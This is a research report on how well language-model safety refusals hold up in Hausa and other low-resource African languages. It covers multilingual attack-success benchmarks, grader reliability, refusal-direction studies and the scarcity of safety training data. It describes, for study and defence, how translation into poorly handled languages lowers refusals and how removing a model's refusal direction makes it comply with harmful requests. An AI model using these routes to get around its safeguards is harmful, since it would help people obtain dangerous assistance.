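| Language quality | 86.2 | 99.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, lost only two points on safety outside English, although its language score fell by 13. Llama 3.1 8B lost 44 points on safety and 66 on language. Its language score of 8.4 means that at least about three quarters of its answers received the lowest mark, given to text that is incomprehensible, mostly in the wrong language or too incomplete to work as an answer. Many of those answers would probably have counted as refusals in HausaSafeLM.

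Azime and colleagues use "incidental non-assistance" for answers that do no harm only because they are incoherent, off topic, unfinished or in the wrong language. This category is narrower than deflection in the TukaBench test set, because TukaBench also counts evasive answers as deflections. A fluent answer that steers the user towards something safer could therefore count as a deflection in TukaBench but a success in AfriGuard.

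Two models can write a language about equally well and still differ in safety. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a model adapted to African languages, scored 46.3 for its use of those languages, almost the same as Google's Gemma 4 31B at 46.8. But its safety score was 55.1, against 68.5 for Gemma.

These scores may be unreliable for two reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol was grading a model from its own family, and language models sometimes give related models higher scores. It also assigned all three marks in a single pass, so bad grammar may have lowered the safety mark, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed not to let it. Human reviewers agreed with 87 to 96 per cent of its labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. However, they did not check Hausa, and they were accepting or rejecting existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than labelling from scratch.

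### Equal attack success, unequal risk

An attack success rate does not measure how many answers were deflections. On the 100 culturally adapted prompts in TukaBench, Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave 10 harmful answers in Hausa, but Sonnet deflected far more often.

If both models improved at Hausa until neither deflected any prompts, at worst every former deflection would become a harmful answer. A more moderate estimate assumes that each model would treat the prompts it newly understood as it treated the others. Its rate of harmful answers would then be its current number of harmful answers divided by its current total of harmful answers and refusals. The table includes an invented weak model for comparison.

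| Model | Harmful | Refused | Deflected | Harmful after improvement: estimate | Harmful after improvement: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 83 | 7 | 11 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 65 | 25 | 13 | 35 |
| Invented weak model | 10 | 30 | 60 | 25 | 70 |

All three models currently have an attack success rate of 10 per cent. The estimate for Sonnet is only slightly higher than for Grok, because Sonnet mostly refuses when it engages with a request. The weak model's harmful answers would more than double even if its willingness to help did not change.

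Something similar seems to have happened with Grok on the locally written Amharic prompts, where Akinode and colleagues recorded fewer deflections but more harmful answers for Grok 4.3 than for Grok 3. Refusals also rose, from 36.7 to 54.2 per cent, so about three quarters of the lost deflections became refusals. Excluding deflections, 26 per cent of Grok 3's answers and 25 per cent of Grok 4.3's were harmful. Grok 4.3 apparently understood more Amharic and was about as willing as Grok 3 to help with harmful requests.

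Better comprehension doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. The same calculation for Hausa gives 45 per cent for Grok 3 and 18 per cent for Grok 4.3, so the newer model deflected less and was also much less likely to help. The Amharic case is also somewhat uncertain, because the margins of error for the two harmful rates overlap slightly (10 to 17 per cent and 15 to 22 per cent).

Models sometimes deflect prompts they understand. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9 per cent of TukaBench's harmful prompts in English, which it certainly understands, and 44.0 per cent in the African languages. Language can reasonably explain only the increase over English, and perhaps not all of it.

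### How reliable are the graders?

These calculations depend on the accuracy of labels from GPT-4.1, the judge in TukaBench. Akinode and colleagues compared its labels with the majority choice of three native speakers on up to 250 answers per language. The labels matched for 79.8 per cent of the answers in Swahili, 69.5 per cent in Hausa and 57.0 per cent in Amharic. Two newer judges did a little better in Hausa and Amharic but worse in Swahili. Gemini 3.5 reached 75.7 per cent in Hausa and 62.6 per cent in Amharic, and Claude Opus 5 reached 73.6 and 60.1 per cent.

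The Amharic result is very poor, since labelling every answer a deflection would have matched the native speakers' labels at least as often. The comparison also leaves out answers that even native speakers found hard to classify, the 36 in Amharic and 8 in Hausa for which the three speakers chose three different labels.

The judge's mistakes seem to be skewed, so averaging probably doesn't cancel most of them out. The next table averages the results for GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. GPT-4.1 graded these models' answers to the 343 locally written prompts, and the native speakers graded the models' answers to a sample of 50 prompts.

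| Language and grader | Harmful | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 61.9% | 16.4% |
| Hausa, native speakers | 50.0% | 39.5% | 10.5% |
| Amharic, GPT-4.1 | 15.3% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| Amharic, native speakers | 24.5% | 14.5% | 61.0% |

The native speakers found far fewer refusals than GPT-4.1 did in both languages. In Hausa they found more harmful answers, and in Amharic mostly more deflections. The 50 prompts may have been harder than average, but a different mix of TukaBench's three sets of harmful prompts cannot explain the gap, because for each of the four models, in both languages, the speakers found fewer refusals than GPT-4.1 had found on any of those sets. The speakers may also have been quicker to call an answer harmful, though they worked from the same definitions. Their labels support the earlier conclusion that the automated attack success rates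 for Hausa are too low, and suggest that the automated refusal rates are too high in both languages.

If GPT-4.1 misses more harm in Hausa than in English, the gap between the two languages will look smaller than it is. This may partly explain TukaBench's finding that attack success hardly rises in African languages.

Some judge models sometimes return no grade for harmful material. When Azime and colleagues were choosing a judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no judgement for 36 per cent of the harmful prompts in African languages, compared with 5 per cent in English. Claude Fable 5 returned none for 71 per cent in African languages and 63 per cent in English. A tester who dropped the ungraded answers would probably lose many of the worst ones, and would lose more of them in Hausa than in English.

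### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

Even with perfect grading, an average cannot show why a model failed. The model may be careless in every language or only in Swahili. The prompt may be difficult for all models, or it may have a bad Swahili translation. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate these causes with an item response model. Examiners use such models to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of results. Here the pupils are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a correct answer is a safe one:

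P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ (theta) is how robust the model is in general.
- δ (delta) is how much better or worse that model does in the language in question.
- β (beta) is how difficult the prompt is in English.
- γ (gamma) is the extra difficulty of the language, for all prompts and all models.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language, after the other terms have had their effect.
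- α (alpha) is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.
- σ (sigma) is a function that turns the result into a probability. Zero becomes 50 per cent, and higher numbers approach 100 per cent.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. For a prompt with α = 2 and β = −0.5, and a model with θ = 1, the sum in English is 2 × 1.5 = 3, which gives a 95 per cent chance of a safe answer. If, in Swahili, δ is −0.2, γ is 0.3 and τ is 0.5, the sum falls to 1 and the chance to 73 per cent. Half of the fall in the sum comes from τ, so the developer should check this prompt's translation before blaming the model.

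The data alone cannot separate γ from τ, because adding 0.1 to a language's γ and subtracting 0.1 from every τ in that language leaves all the predictions the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 of their 315 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and kept τ close to zero for those. They also assumed that τ is small for most of the other prompts and large for a few.

In simulated data, this method of choosing anchor prompts worked well when some prompts were harder in other languages and some were easier. When half the prompts were harder and none were easier, 60 per cent of the chosen anchors were bad, which is worse than picking at random. A carelessly translated Kanuri test could produce the same pattern, and the translation's faults would then appear in the model as effects of the language.

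The study covered ten languages, and Swahili was the only African one. It ran each prompt ten times through 61 configurations, producing about 1.9 million answers. The configurations were 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each with up to four settings for how random its answers were. GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in any other language, contrary to the usual expectation. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Anthropic. Different settings of one model behave much alike, so the researchers' smaller analysis, with one setting per model, is a fairer measure. In that analysis, 6 of 16 models were most vulnerable in English. DeepSeek's result means little because its overall attack success rate was only about 3 per cent. Grok's gap was large, with attacks succeeding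 22.0 per cent of the time in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali.

Failure to understand the prompts does not fully explain why Grok looked safer in other languages. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to find answers that showed such a failure, and these made up only 2.2 per cent. After they corrected for these answers, Grok's attack success rate was still 6 to 9 points higher in English than in the low-resource languages. In a second set of prompts, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. The first set also had 22, but the XSafety group included eight OpenAI configurations that were not in the first group and eight fewer from Grok. Some models therefore do seem to be less safe in English, but which ones depends partly on the test.

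The item response model would need a third outcome, deflection, before it could work for a language that language models can barely write. It allows only for safe and unsafe answers, and Zhang and colleagues treated irrelevant or incoherent answers as missing data. This had little effect when such answers made up 0.7 per cent of the total. If most answers in Kanuri or Fulfulde are deflections, as seems likely for small models, the calculation would use only the minority of prompts the model understood.

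Grading errors are a problem here too. Two of the researchers agreed with GPT-5.2's safe or unsafe labels 93 and 97 per cent of the time, but they relied on Google Translate for Swahili. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a sample instead, it agreed with GPT-5.2 on 94 per cent of the labels. Yet with Claude's labels, GPT-4o mini's attack success rate rose by almost half, from 6.6 to 9.7 per cent. When few answers are harmful, changing a few labels can change the rate substantially.

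### What a test should report

A sound test in Hausa, or in any language that models handle poorly, should report at least the following:

- **Harmful prompts:** the rates of harmful answers, refusals and deflections, in the language and in English, for the same prompts.
- **Harmless prompts:** the rates of helpful answers, refusals and deflections. Many deflections here are a sign that the model doesn't understand the language.
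- **Language quality:** a separate grade, so that a clear refusal and a garbled one do not count as the same thing.
- **The grader:** its agreement with native speakers in that language, and which labels it confuses with which.
- **The prompts:** a check by native speakers. Those who rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts that Zhang and colleagues used found problems in 11 per cent of the translations. One turned a phrase about stealing a car into one about warming it up.
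- **Repeated runs:** the variation between them, with margins of error. In the same study, answers in low-resource languages varied more from one run to the next.

Testers can also use native speakers' labels to correct the published rates. Suppose a judge sorts 1,000 Hausa answers into 800 refusals, 100 harmful answers and 100 deflections. Native speakers then check a random sample of 100 refusals and all the answers in the other two groups. They find harm in 20 of the refusals, 90 of the answers judged harmful and 10 of the deflections. Scaling the 20 up to all 800 refusals gives 160, so the estimated total is 160 + 90 + 10 = 260 harmful answers. The attack success rate is therefore about 26 per cent, compared with 10 per cent using the judge's labels alone.

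Akinode and colleagues paid annotators $0.20 per labelled answer. At that price, having three people label each of those 300 answers would cost $180 per model. Kanuri and Fulfulde speakers with the right experience may be harder to find and may charge more, but they would need to read the same number of answers.

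## Why refusals learned in English weaken in other languages

How well refusals learned in English carry over to another language depends on what the model computes between the prompt and the first word of its answer. Researchers can measure these computations in open models, whose developers publish the weights.

### From a prompt to a refusal direction

After software splits a prompt into tokens, the model looks up a list of numbers for each token. In Qwen2.5-7B, each list has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers of calculation. Each layer adjusts a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so the word "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about money as in one about a river, but ends up with different ones. A token's list at a given layer is the model's internal state at that point. Researchers mostly use the state at the end of the prompt because it can reflect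 the whole request.

To find the refusal direction, they run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the states for each group and subtract one average from the other:

r = (average state on harmful prompts) − (average state on harmless prompts)

Suppose an internal state had only two numbers. If the averages in English were (5, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be (4, 0). Harmful prompts would differ from harmless ones, on average, only in the first number.

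In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found in English-language experiments that removing this direction from models' internal states made them stop refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

However, the subtraction captures every average difference between the two groups of prompts, including differences in length and style. It can also mix recognising harm with refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), which examined one model in English and several Indian languages, found that recognition and refusal had separate directions, almost at right angles. Signs of harm appeared in the middle layers, in nearly the same direction in every language, and the change that produced a refusal came later. A direction measured halfway through a model may therefore reflect recognition more than refusal.

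### The LoDNA results

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) provides the only measurements of this kind in Hausa. Its LoDNA dataset is based on Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a responsible model should decline. LoDNA covers Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and Twi, a language of Ghana. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions to produce literal versions, then rewrote those to adapt them culturally.

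The team calculated a refusal direction for English and for each African language in three models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then asked how much of the English direction appeared in the other one, a quantity they call the retained component:

retained component = (r_English · r_Hausa) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the Hausa direction in the two-number example were (1, 3), the top of the fraction would be 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4 and the bottom would be 4 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 16, which gives 25 per cent. The model would be separating harmful from harmless prompts in Hausa, but mostly along the second number, which is zero in the English direction.

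For literal Hausa prompts in Qwen2.5, the real figures were 3.03 ÷ 311.94, or about 1 per cent. For Swahili in Llama they were 4.73 ÷ 17.32, or about 27 per cent. The table gives all the results at layer 16, roughly halfway through each model.

| Language | Mistral: literal | Mistral: adapted | Llama: literal | Llama: adapted | Qwen2.5: literal | Qwen2.5: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | −0.6% | −2.9% | −1.6% | −3.7% | 1.0% | −2.2% |
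| Twi | 3.7% | 2.4% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | 1.9% | −7.4% | −7.6% | −1.2% | 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | −7.7% | 27.3% | 27.7% | −1.1% | −2.3% |

A negative value means that harmful prompts lay slightly towards the harmless side of the English direction. Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10 per cent.

A low value can arise because a language's vector is short, because it points in a different direction from the English one, or both. In Qwen2.5, the Hausa vector was about 30 per cent as long as the English one and almost at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. Cosine similarity compares directions regardless of length, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In Llama, the Swahili vector was about 59 per cent as long as the English one, with a cosine similarity of 0.46.

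Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models understand the harmful requests but do not connect them to refusal. Their behavioural evidence is mixed. The average probability that a model would produce a phrase from a fixed list of refusals was about 1 per cent, but this is not a refusal rate, because a refusal worded differently would not count. The measure also ranked the languages differently from the retained component in Llama. Hausa had the highest probability, at 3.6 per cent for literal prompts, and Swahili was near the bottom at 0.2 per cent, although the component was by far the best retained in Swahili.

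The paper's clearest example of understanding without refusal is a Swahili answer from Mistral, which it describes as coherent and compliant. But in a comment beside the example, the reviewer wrote that the model failed to understand the literal prompt and had a limited understanding of the adapted one. This makes it hard to rule out the simpler explanation that the model did not understand the request.

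### A universal direction, or not

Wang and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They tested models in 14 languages, all of which except Yoruba have far more text than Hausa, and called a language "safety-aligned" if models reliably refused harmful requests in it. Refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel. Removing the English direction made models comply with most harmful requests in every language, and removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had the same effect.

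Adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 9B brought compliance close to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba compliance fell only from 58 to 28 per cent. Wang and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to languages with extremely little data.

The choice of languages explains part of the disagreement. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the earlier method on Qwen2.5-14B, using the same prompts translated into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one and worked almost as well. The Bashkir direction was at right angles to the English one, and removing it barely affected refusals in English. Adding the English direction still cut compliance from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik. The starting figures are probably too high, because the automatic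 grader, WildGuard, may count muddled answers as compliance. Still, with nearly the same prompts and method, moving to languages with less text was enough to produce a result much like LoDNA's.

Results also depend on which layer is measured. Ivanova found that the Bashkir direction resembled the English one most at layers 35 to 40, later than layer 30, where she had measured the English direction. For Tajik, the resemblance peaked earlier, at layers 20 to 25. Wang and colleagues searched each model for the layer and token position where removing the direction reduced refusals most. Oppong and colleagues report their main figures at layer 16 for every language and model, so they may have missed a stronger signal at another layer.

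The studies also averaged over different prompts. Before computing their Yoruba direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts that the model was inclined to answer, while LoDNA kept all the harmful prompts, whether or not the model refused them.

The most serious problem is that LoDNA's harmless prompts came from different sources. The English ones came from a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, the Hausa and Swahili ones from Aya (a multilingual collection of questions and answers), and the Twi ones from a set of English-Twi translations. The Hausa direction therefore includes the difference between Do-Not-Answer questions and Aya questions, while the English direction includes a different contrast. The two directions could differ even if the model represented harm identically in both languages. The English prompts also seem to have varied between comparisons, since the denominator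 for Qwen2.5 was 325 in the Swahili comparison and 234 in the Twi one.

The earlier study has the opposite weakness. Wang and colleagues translated the same harmful and harmless prompts into every language, which makes the comparison fairer. But the harmful prompts came from different English datasets than the harmless ones. Any difference in length or phrasing between them would survive translation and make the directions look more similar across languages than the model's handling of harm is.

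LoDNA's figure of 1 per cent for Hausa is therefore probably too low. The claim of universality is also too strong for languages with little text. Recalculating the Hausa direction at every layer, using translations of the English harmless prompts, would show how much of the gap is real.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request because its internal state doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does so too weakly to trigger a refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the representation is often present but too weak. Using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they calculated one harmfulness direction from ten languages with plentiful text, then scored prompts in 23 languages by how far their internal representations lay along it.

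In Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba and three Asian low-resource languages, harmful prompts still mostly scored higher than harmless ones, even where the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower than they did in English. Suppose, for illustration, that harmless prompts score about 2 in English, harmful ones score about 10, and the model refuses anything above 7. If the scores in Swahili are 0 and 5, they still separate the two groups, but the model refuses nothing because both are below 7. Adding the direction to the internal states restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed more of it. Some proposed repairs rely on this effect. Some harmful prompts were still not refused, so low scores cannot be the whole explanation.

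The harmless prompts in that study were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test with XSTest, which contains both harmful questions and harmless ones worded like them. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal states for English prompts and applied it to translations. They report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

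With easy harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier scored 0.99 in Swahili and 0.98 in Amharic. With XSTest, those scores fell to 0.79 and 0.56, while French stayed at 0.99. Aya Expanse 8B gave similar results. Prompt length alone gave a score of 0.69 on the easy set. Much of the apparent recognition of harm in low-resource languages therefore seems to depend on superficial cues.

A classifier trained in English can fail in Swahili because the model's activations don't encode whether a Swahili prompt is harmful, or because they encode it in a different direction than in English. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) trained a separate classifier in each of 18 languages, using harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same sentence structure. In Swahili, AUROC was at least 0.85 in all three models. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUROC fell close to chance in the later layers.

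These results suggest that the models separate harmful from harmless Swahili prompts, but partly along a direction that does not trigger the refusals learned in English. In Yoruba and Zulu, the models may lose much of this distinction. The Swahili result is somewhat uncertain because a classifier could learn to recognize the words that typically replaced the harmful phrases instead of learning to detect harm.

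Ifebi and colleagues also measured the angle between the harm-related direction in English and the one in each of the other languages. It was 40 to 65 degrees for languages with plenty of text and 85 to 90 degrees for the group with the least, which included Yoruba and Zulu. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so the method found almost nothing in common between English and the languages in that group. But the angles were wide even for Spanish and French, in which models refuse reliably, so the angle alone poorly predicts how a model will behave.

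None of these three studies includes Hausa. TukaBench placed Hausa just below Swahili in how well models handled it, so models may process Hausa more like Swahili than like Yoruba, but this is a guess about their internal states based on their behaviour.

### The cost of extra tokens

An inefficient tokeniser can weaken refusals by breaking a harmful word into fragments that also occur in harmless words. The model's early layers then have to combine the fragments to recover the word's meaning, which they have had little training to do. The extra tokens also take up more of the limited amount of text that a model can process at once, and they make the language more expensive to use because companies charge by the token.

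Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, counted tokens in professional translations of the same sentences. With the tokeniser for OpenAI's GPT-5, English took 1.22 tokens per word and Hausa 1.64, which is 1.35 times as many. The ratio was 1.54 for Swahili, 1.57 for Twi and 7.36 for Amharic. The highest ratio was 8.92, for Bambara written in N'Ko, a West African script.

Somide estimates that a service handling a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output, would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $247,000 in Hausa. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens has room for about 105,000 English words or 78,000 Hausa words. These estimates assume that a text has the same number of words in every language, so Hausa will cost more if it needs more words than English to say the same thing, and less if it needs fewer.

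GPT-4's tokeniser used 1.74 times as many tokens per word for Hausa as for English, but GPT-5's uses a modest 1.35 times as many. Extra tokens do not explain the LoDNA results well. Swahili and Twi need almost the same number of tokens per word with GPT-5's tokeniser, yet in Llama they retained 27 and 6 per cent of the English direction, respectively. Hausa needs fewer tokens than either but retained less than Twi in every model. The comparison is approximate because the models in LoDNA have their own tokenisers.

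Amharic supports the theory better. Native speakers who reviewed the LoDNA answers found repeated prompts, non-words and, from Qwen2.5, Chinese text. Oppong and colleagues accept that fragmentation on this scale probably distorted their measurements, apart from any effect on refusal.

Plenty of training text seems to make up for some token fragmentation. Qwen2.5 used similar numbers of tokens per word of the English original for Hindi (5.3) and Amharic (5.2), but Balani and Panda found that the harder prompts lowered AUROC by only 0.07 in Hindi, compared with 0.42 in Amharic. Resource level and token count were so closely related across their nine languages that Balani and Panda could not determine statistically which one mattered.

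*The Token Tax* (2025) evaluated ten models in 16 African languages and found that more tokens per word were associated with lower accuracy on test questions. The relationship was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons, and the study measured knowledge, not refusals. Languages that need more tokens per word also tend to have little training text, so the correlation does not show that splitting words caused the errors.

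### Thin text, English in the middle and local references

The best-supported explanation is the amount of text in a language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied a related direction in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, a larger open model. This direction is the difference between the model's internal state when it acts as its usual helpful assistant and when it plays another character. They compared each language's direction with the English one and with the language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

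Languages with more pages had directions closer to the English one, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The trend held after the researchers allowed for differences in tokenisation. Spanish was closest to English, with a cosine similarity of 0.91, and Swahili was furthest, at 0.38. Two separate runs in Swahili agreed at 0.89, so noise cannot account for most of the distance.

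The Swahili figure is far above the −0.02 that Oppong and colleagues found in Qwen2.5. Yoo and colleagues used a bigger model and measured something other than refusal, but they also translated the same prompts into every language, which is another reason to suspect that LoDNA's mismatched prompts lowered its figures.

Chinese did not fit the trend. It has one of the largest shares of web pages, and Qwen's developer is Chinese, but the cosine similarity between Chinese and English was only 0.62. The content of the training evidently matters as well as the amount of text. These two factors are hard to separate for African languages, because a language with few web pages usually also has few training examples of refusals.

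Another possible explanation is that refusals learned in English apply to a Hausa request only if the model converts it into an English-like internal state early enough. Earlier studies found that models trained mostly on English often pass through such states when they process other languages. This explanation fits the success of English directions in well-resourced languages, and also a LoDNA answer in which Qwen2.5 mistook a Twi prompt for Wolof and replied in French.

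However, Ifebi and colleagues found that the angles between English and the other languages stayed about the same throughout their models, whereas a conversion of this kind should bring the languages closer together in the later layers. None of these studies tested the explanation directly, for instance by replacing a model's internal state on a Hausa prompt with its state on the English equivalent and checking whether it then refused.

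Unfamiliar cultural references seem to worsen the problem only slightly, at least by LoDNA's measure. Cultural adaptation lowered the retained component by 2 to 3 percentage points in all three models in Hausa, but sometimes raised it in Amharic and Swahili. The fixed refusal phrases were slightly more likely after adapted Hausa prompts than after literal ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the internal measurements.

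LoDNA is a weak test of culture. In one of the published Swahili examples, the only change was a more colloquial word for "fake". In a Hausa example, the adaptation changed the subject of the question from Native Americans to people from India born in America. The literal and adapted directions were also bound to be similar (their cosine similarity was between 0.95 and 1.00), because both calculations subtracted the same harmless prompts.

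TukaBench is a better test. In it, local content made models refuse less often in English too, so the problem would remain even if refusals learned in English transferred perfectly to other languages.

### Larger models, and languages nobody has measured

Most of these measurements come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, released in 2024 or early 2025. Outside researchers cannot repeat them on GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies do not publish those models' internal numbers. The best of these closed models may differ from the open ones, judging by their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 refused almost as often in African languages as in English on TukaBench, which would be surprising if it retained only 1 per cent of its English refusal direction in Hausa. Either its refusal direction carries over much better or Anthropic trained it to refuse in more languages. Anthropic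 could check by doing the same subtraction on its own model.

No study has measured a refusal direction in Kanuri or Fulfulde. Both have less digital text than Hausa, so small models will most likely have a refusal direction in these languages that shares little with the English one, as in Bashkir, and distinguish only weakly between harmful and harmless prompts, as in Yoruba. Fulfulde written in Adlam may also break into as many tokens as Bambara written in N'Ko, because both scripts have little text online. But the amount of text doesn't reliably predict the result for any one language. Twi almost certainly has less text than Hausa, yet it retained more of the English direction in all three LoDNA models.

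## Why safety training data is scarce

A model learns a language from ordinary text, but that text does not teach it what to refuse. Developers also need harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmless requests paired with useful answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. A safety classifier needs labelled prompts, and labelled answers if it also screens answers. Native speakers have to check all of this material, because a model trained on garbled or mislabelled examples learns the mistakes.

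English has plenty of every kind of data used for safety training. Hausa has a little of each kind, while Kanuri and Fulfulde have some ordinary text and almost nothing else.

### How much data exists

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a collection of web pages in 193 languages and gives the word count for each. English has 2.86 trillion words, Hausa 152.6 million and Nigerian Fulfulde 5.1 million, while Kanuri has 2.7 million, roughly the length of thirty novels. The collection has about 19,000 English words for each Hausa word and more than a million for each Kanuri word.

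Hausa has a fairly large amount of text for an African language, about a fifth as much as Swahili but three and a half times as much as Yoruba. This fits the results in TukaBench, where models handled Hausa a little worse than Swahili and better than Yoruba.

The counts probably overstate how much of the text is useful. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) examined a later release of the collection and found that Bible websites supplied more than half of the pages in up to 25 languages. The problem was worst in small collections, especially African ones. A model trained mostly on scripture in a language might not learn the words for a phishing link or a stolen bank PIN.

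Lines in the Kanuri pages written in Latin script average 229 words, compared with 27 in Hausa and 38 in Nigerian Fulfulde. Ordinary prose rarely has lines that long, so some of these pages may be long lists, badly extracted documents or text in another language.

The table compares this web text with the other materials. "No count" means the sources used here give no figure, though some data may exist.

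| Material | Hausa | Kanuri | Fulfulde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 152.6 million words on 315,900 pages | 2.4 million words in Latin letters and 0.3 million in Arabic script, on 2,717 pages | 5.1 million words on 7,760 pages (Nigerian) |
| Sentences paired with a translation | 8,665 in one news collection | about 4,000 | no count |
| Transcribed speech | some collections, no total | no count | about 10 hours (Maasina) |
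| Text labelled for other tasks | several sets, for news topics and sentiment among others | 3,000 sentences | no count |
| Labelled offensive text | about 800 posts and 170 stereotypes | none known | none known |
| Safe and unsafe prompts with answers | 1,964 in AfriGuard, plus HausaSafeLM | none known | none known |

Even the Hausa translations should be used with care. According to *Natural language processing for African languages*, 5,898 of them come from a collection made in Iran. The researchers added 2,767 sentences from news sites that cover Nigeria and West Africa, so that the data would include text about the places where Hausa speakers live.

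Shaw and colleagues took 2,001 of the Kanuri sentences from the examples in the 1981 grammar. Those sentences illustrate grammar and don't closely resemble what people write to a chatbot. Native speakers translated another 2,000 for the study. Half of these use vocabulary from humanitarian work, including child protection and mental health, and may be the closest thing Kanuri has to a public set of sentences about harm.

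Van der Westhuizen and colleagues used ten hours of Fulfulde speech from Malian radio and gathered about 666,000 words of Maasina Fulfulde text from Wikipedia, newspapers, blogs and religious texts. Adding the text barely improved their model's predictions of what people said on the radio, and they concluded that the written and spoken styles didn't match. A safety classifier trained on text like this could have the same problem, since people often type to a chatbot much as they talk.

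Some resources that mention a language contain no data in that language. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian language technology, lists an audio-visual collection in which native speakers of Fulfulde and other languages speak English.

The 170 Hausa stereotypes come from *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,206 stereotypes in 15 African languages through a telephone survey of 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. None of them are in Kanuri or Fulfulde. Stereotype lists and hate-speech collections such as AfriHate (2025) can help a classifier recognise abuse, but they are less useful for recognising requests for dangerous assistance, which are often polite and free of slurs.

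### How researchers built AfriGuard

AfriGuard, by Azime and colleagues, is the most fully documented safety dataset that includes Hausa. It contains about 19,700 prompts in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, along with English versions.

The team first chose ten categories of harm, drawing on JailbreakBench, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, African work on AI policy, and consultations with two specialists in AI ethics and governance in Africa. Their list includes privacy and intellectual property, but Lemofouet and colleagues had dropped privacy violation and copyright from their dataset. The two teams, both working on Hausa, disagreed about which harms matter.

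The team then set out to write realistic scenarios for each country. Some models it tried lacked information about recent events, and some refused to write about sensitive topics. The team settled on Grok 3 and used it to generate about 500 scenarios in English for each group of countries, each with a mild version and an extreme one.

Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba had the same five countries (Nigeria, Niger, Chad, Cameroon and Benin) and the same number of scenarios, so the three languages probably share one set. If they do, the Hausa prompts may barely cover problems particular to northern Nigeria.

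Three native speakers from the relevant country rated each scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity on a five-point scale, where 3 or above counted as good. Nearly all the Hausa scenarios were rated good, while Wolof had the lowest share, at about 85 per cent. The raters could reject bad scenarios at this step, but they could not add harms that Grok 3 had left out.

Grok 3 then wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for each scenario. In one scenario, fraudsters pose as a charity for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The prompts include a harmless question about how to register a charity there and a harmful request for help with the fraud. Both concern charities in the same city, so a classifier cannot separate them by topic and has to learn another difference, ideally their purpose. However, the harmful prompt is also more than twice as long as the harmless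 one. If that is common in AfriGuard, a classifier could partly learn to flag long prompts.

Three native speakers labelled each prompt safe or unsafe and chose a category. In Hausa, all three gave the same safety label 99.2 per cent of the time. This is impressive, but the task was fairly easy because the instructions to Grok 3 asked for prompts that were either benign or "highly dangerous or illegal", with nothing in between. Where agreement was low at first, the team also asked annotators to review their labels, without telling them which were in dispute. A classifier trained on these prompts will have had few borderline examples to learn from.

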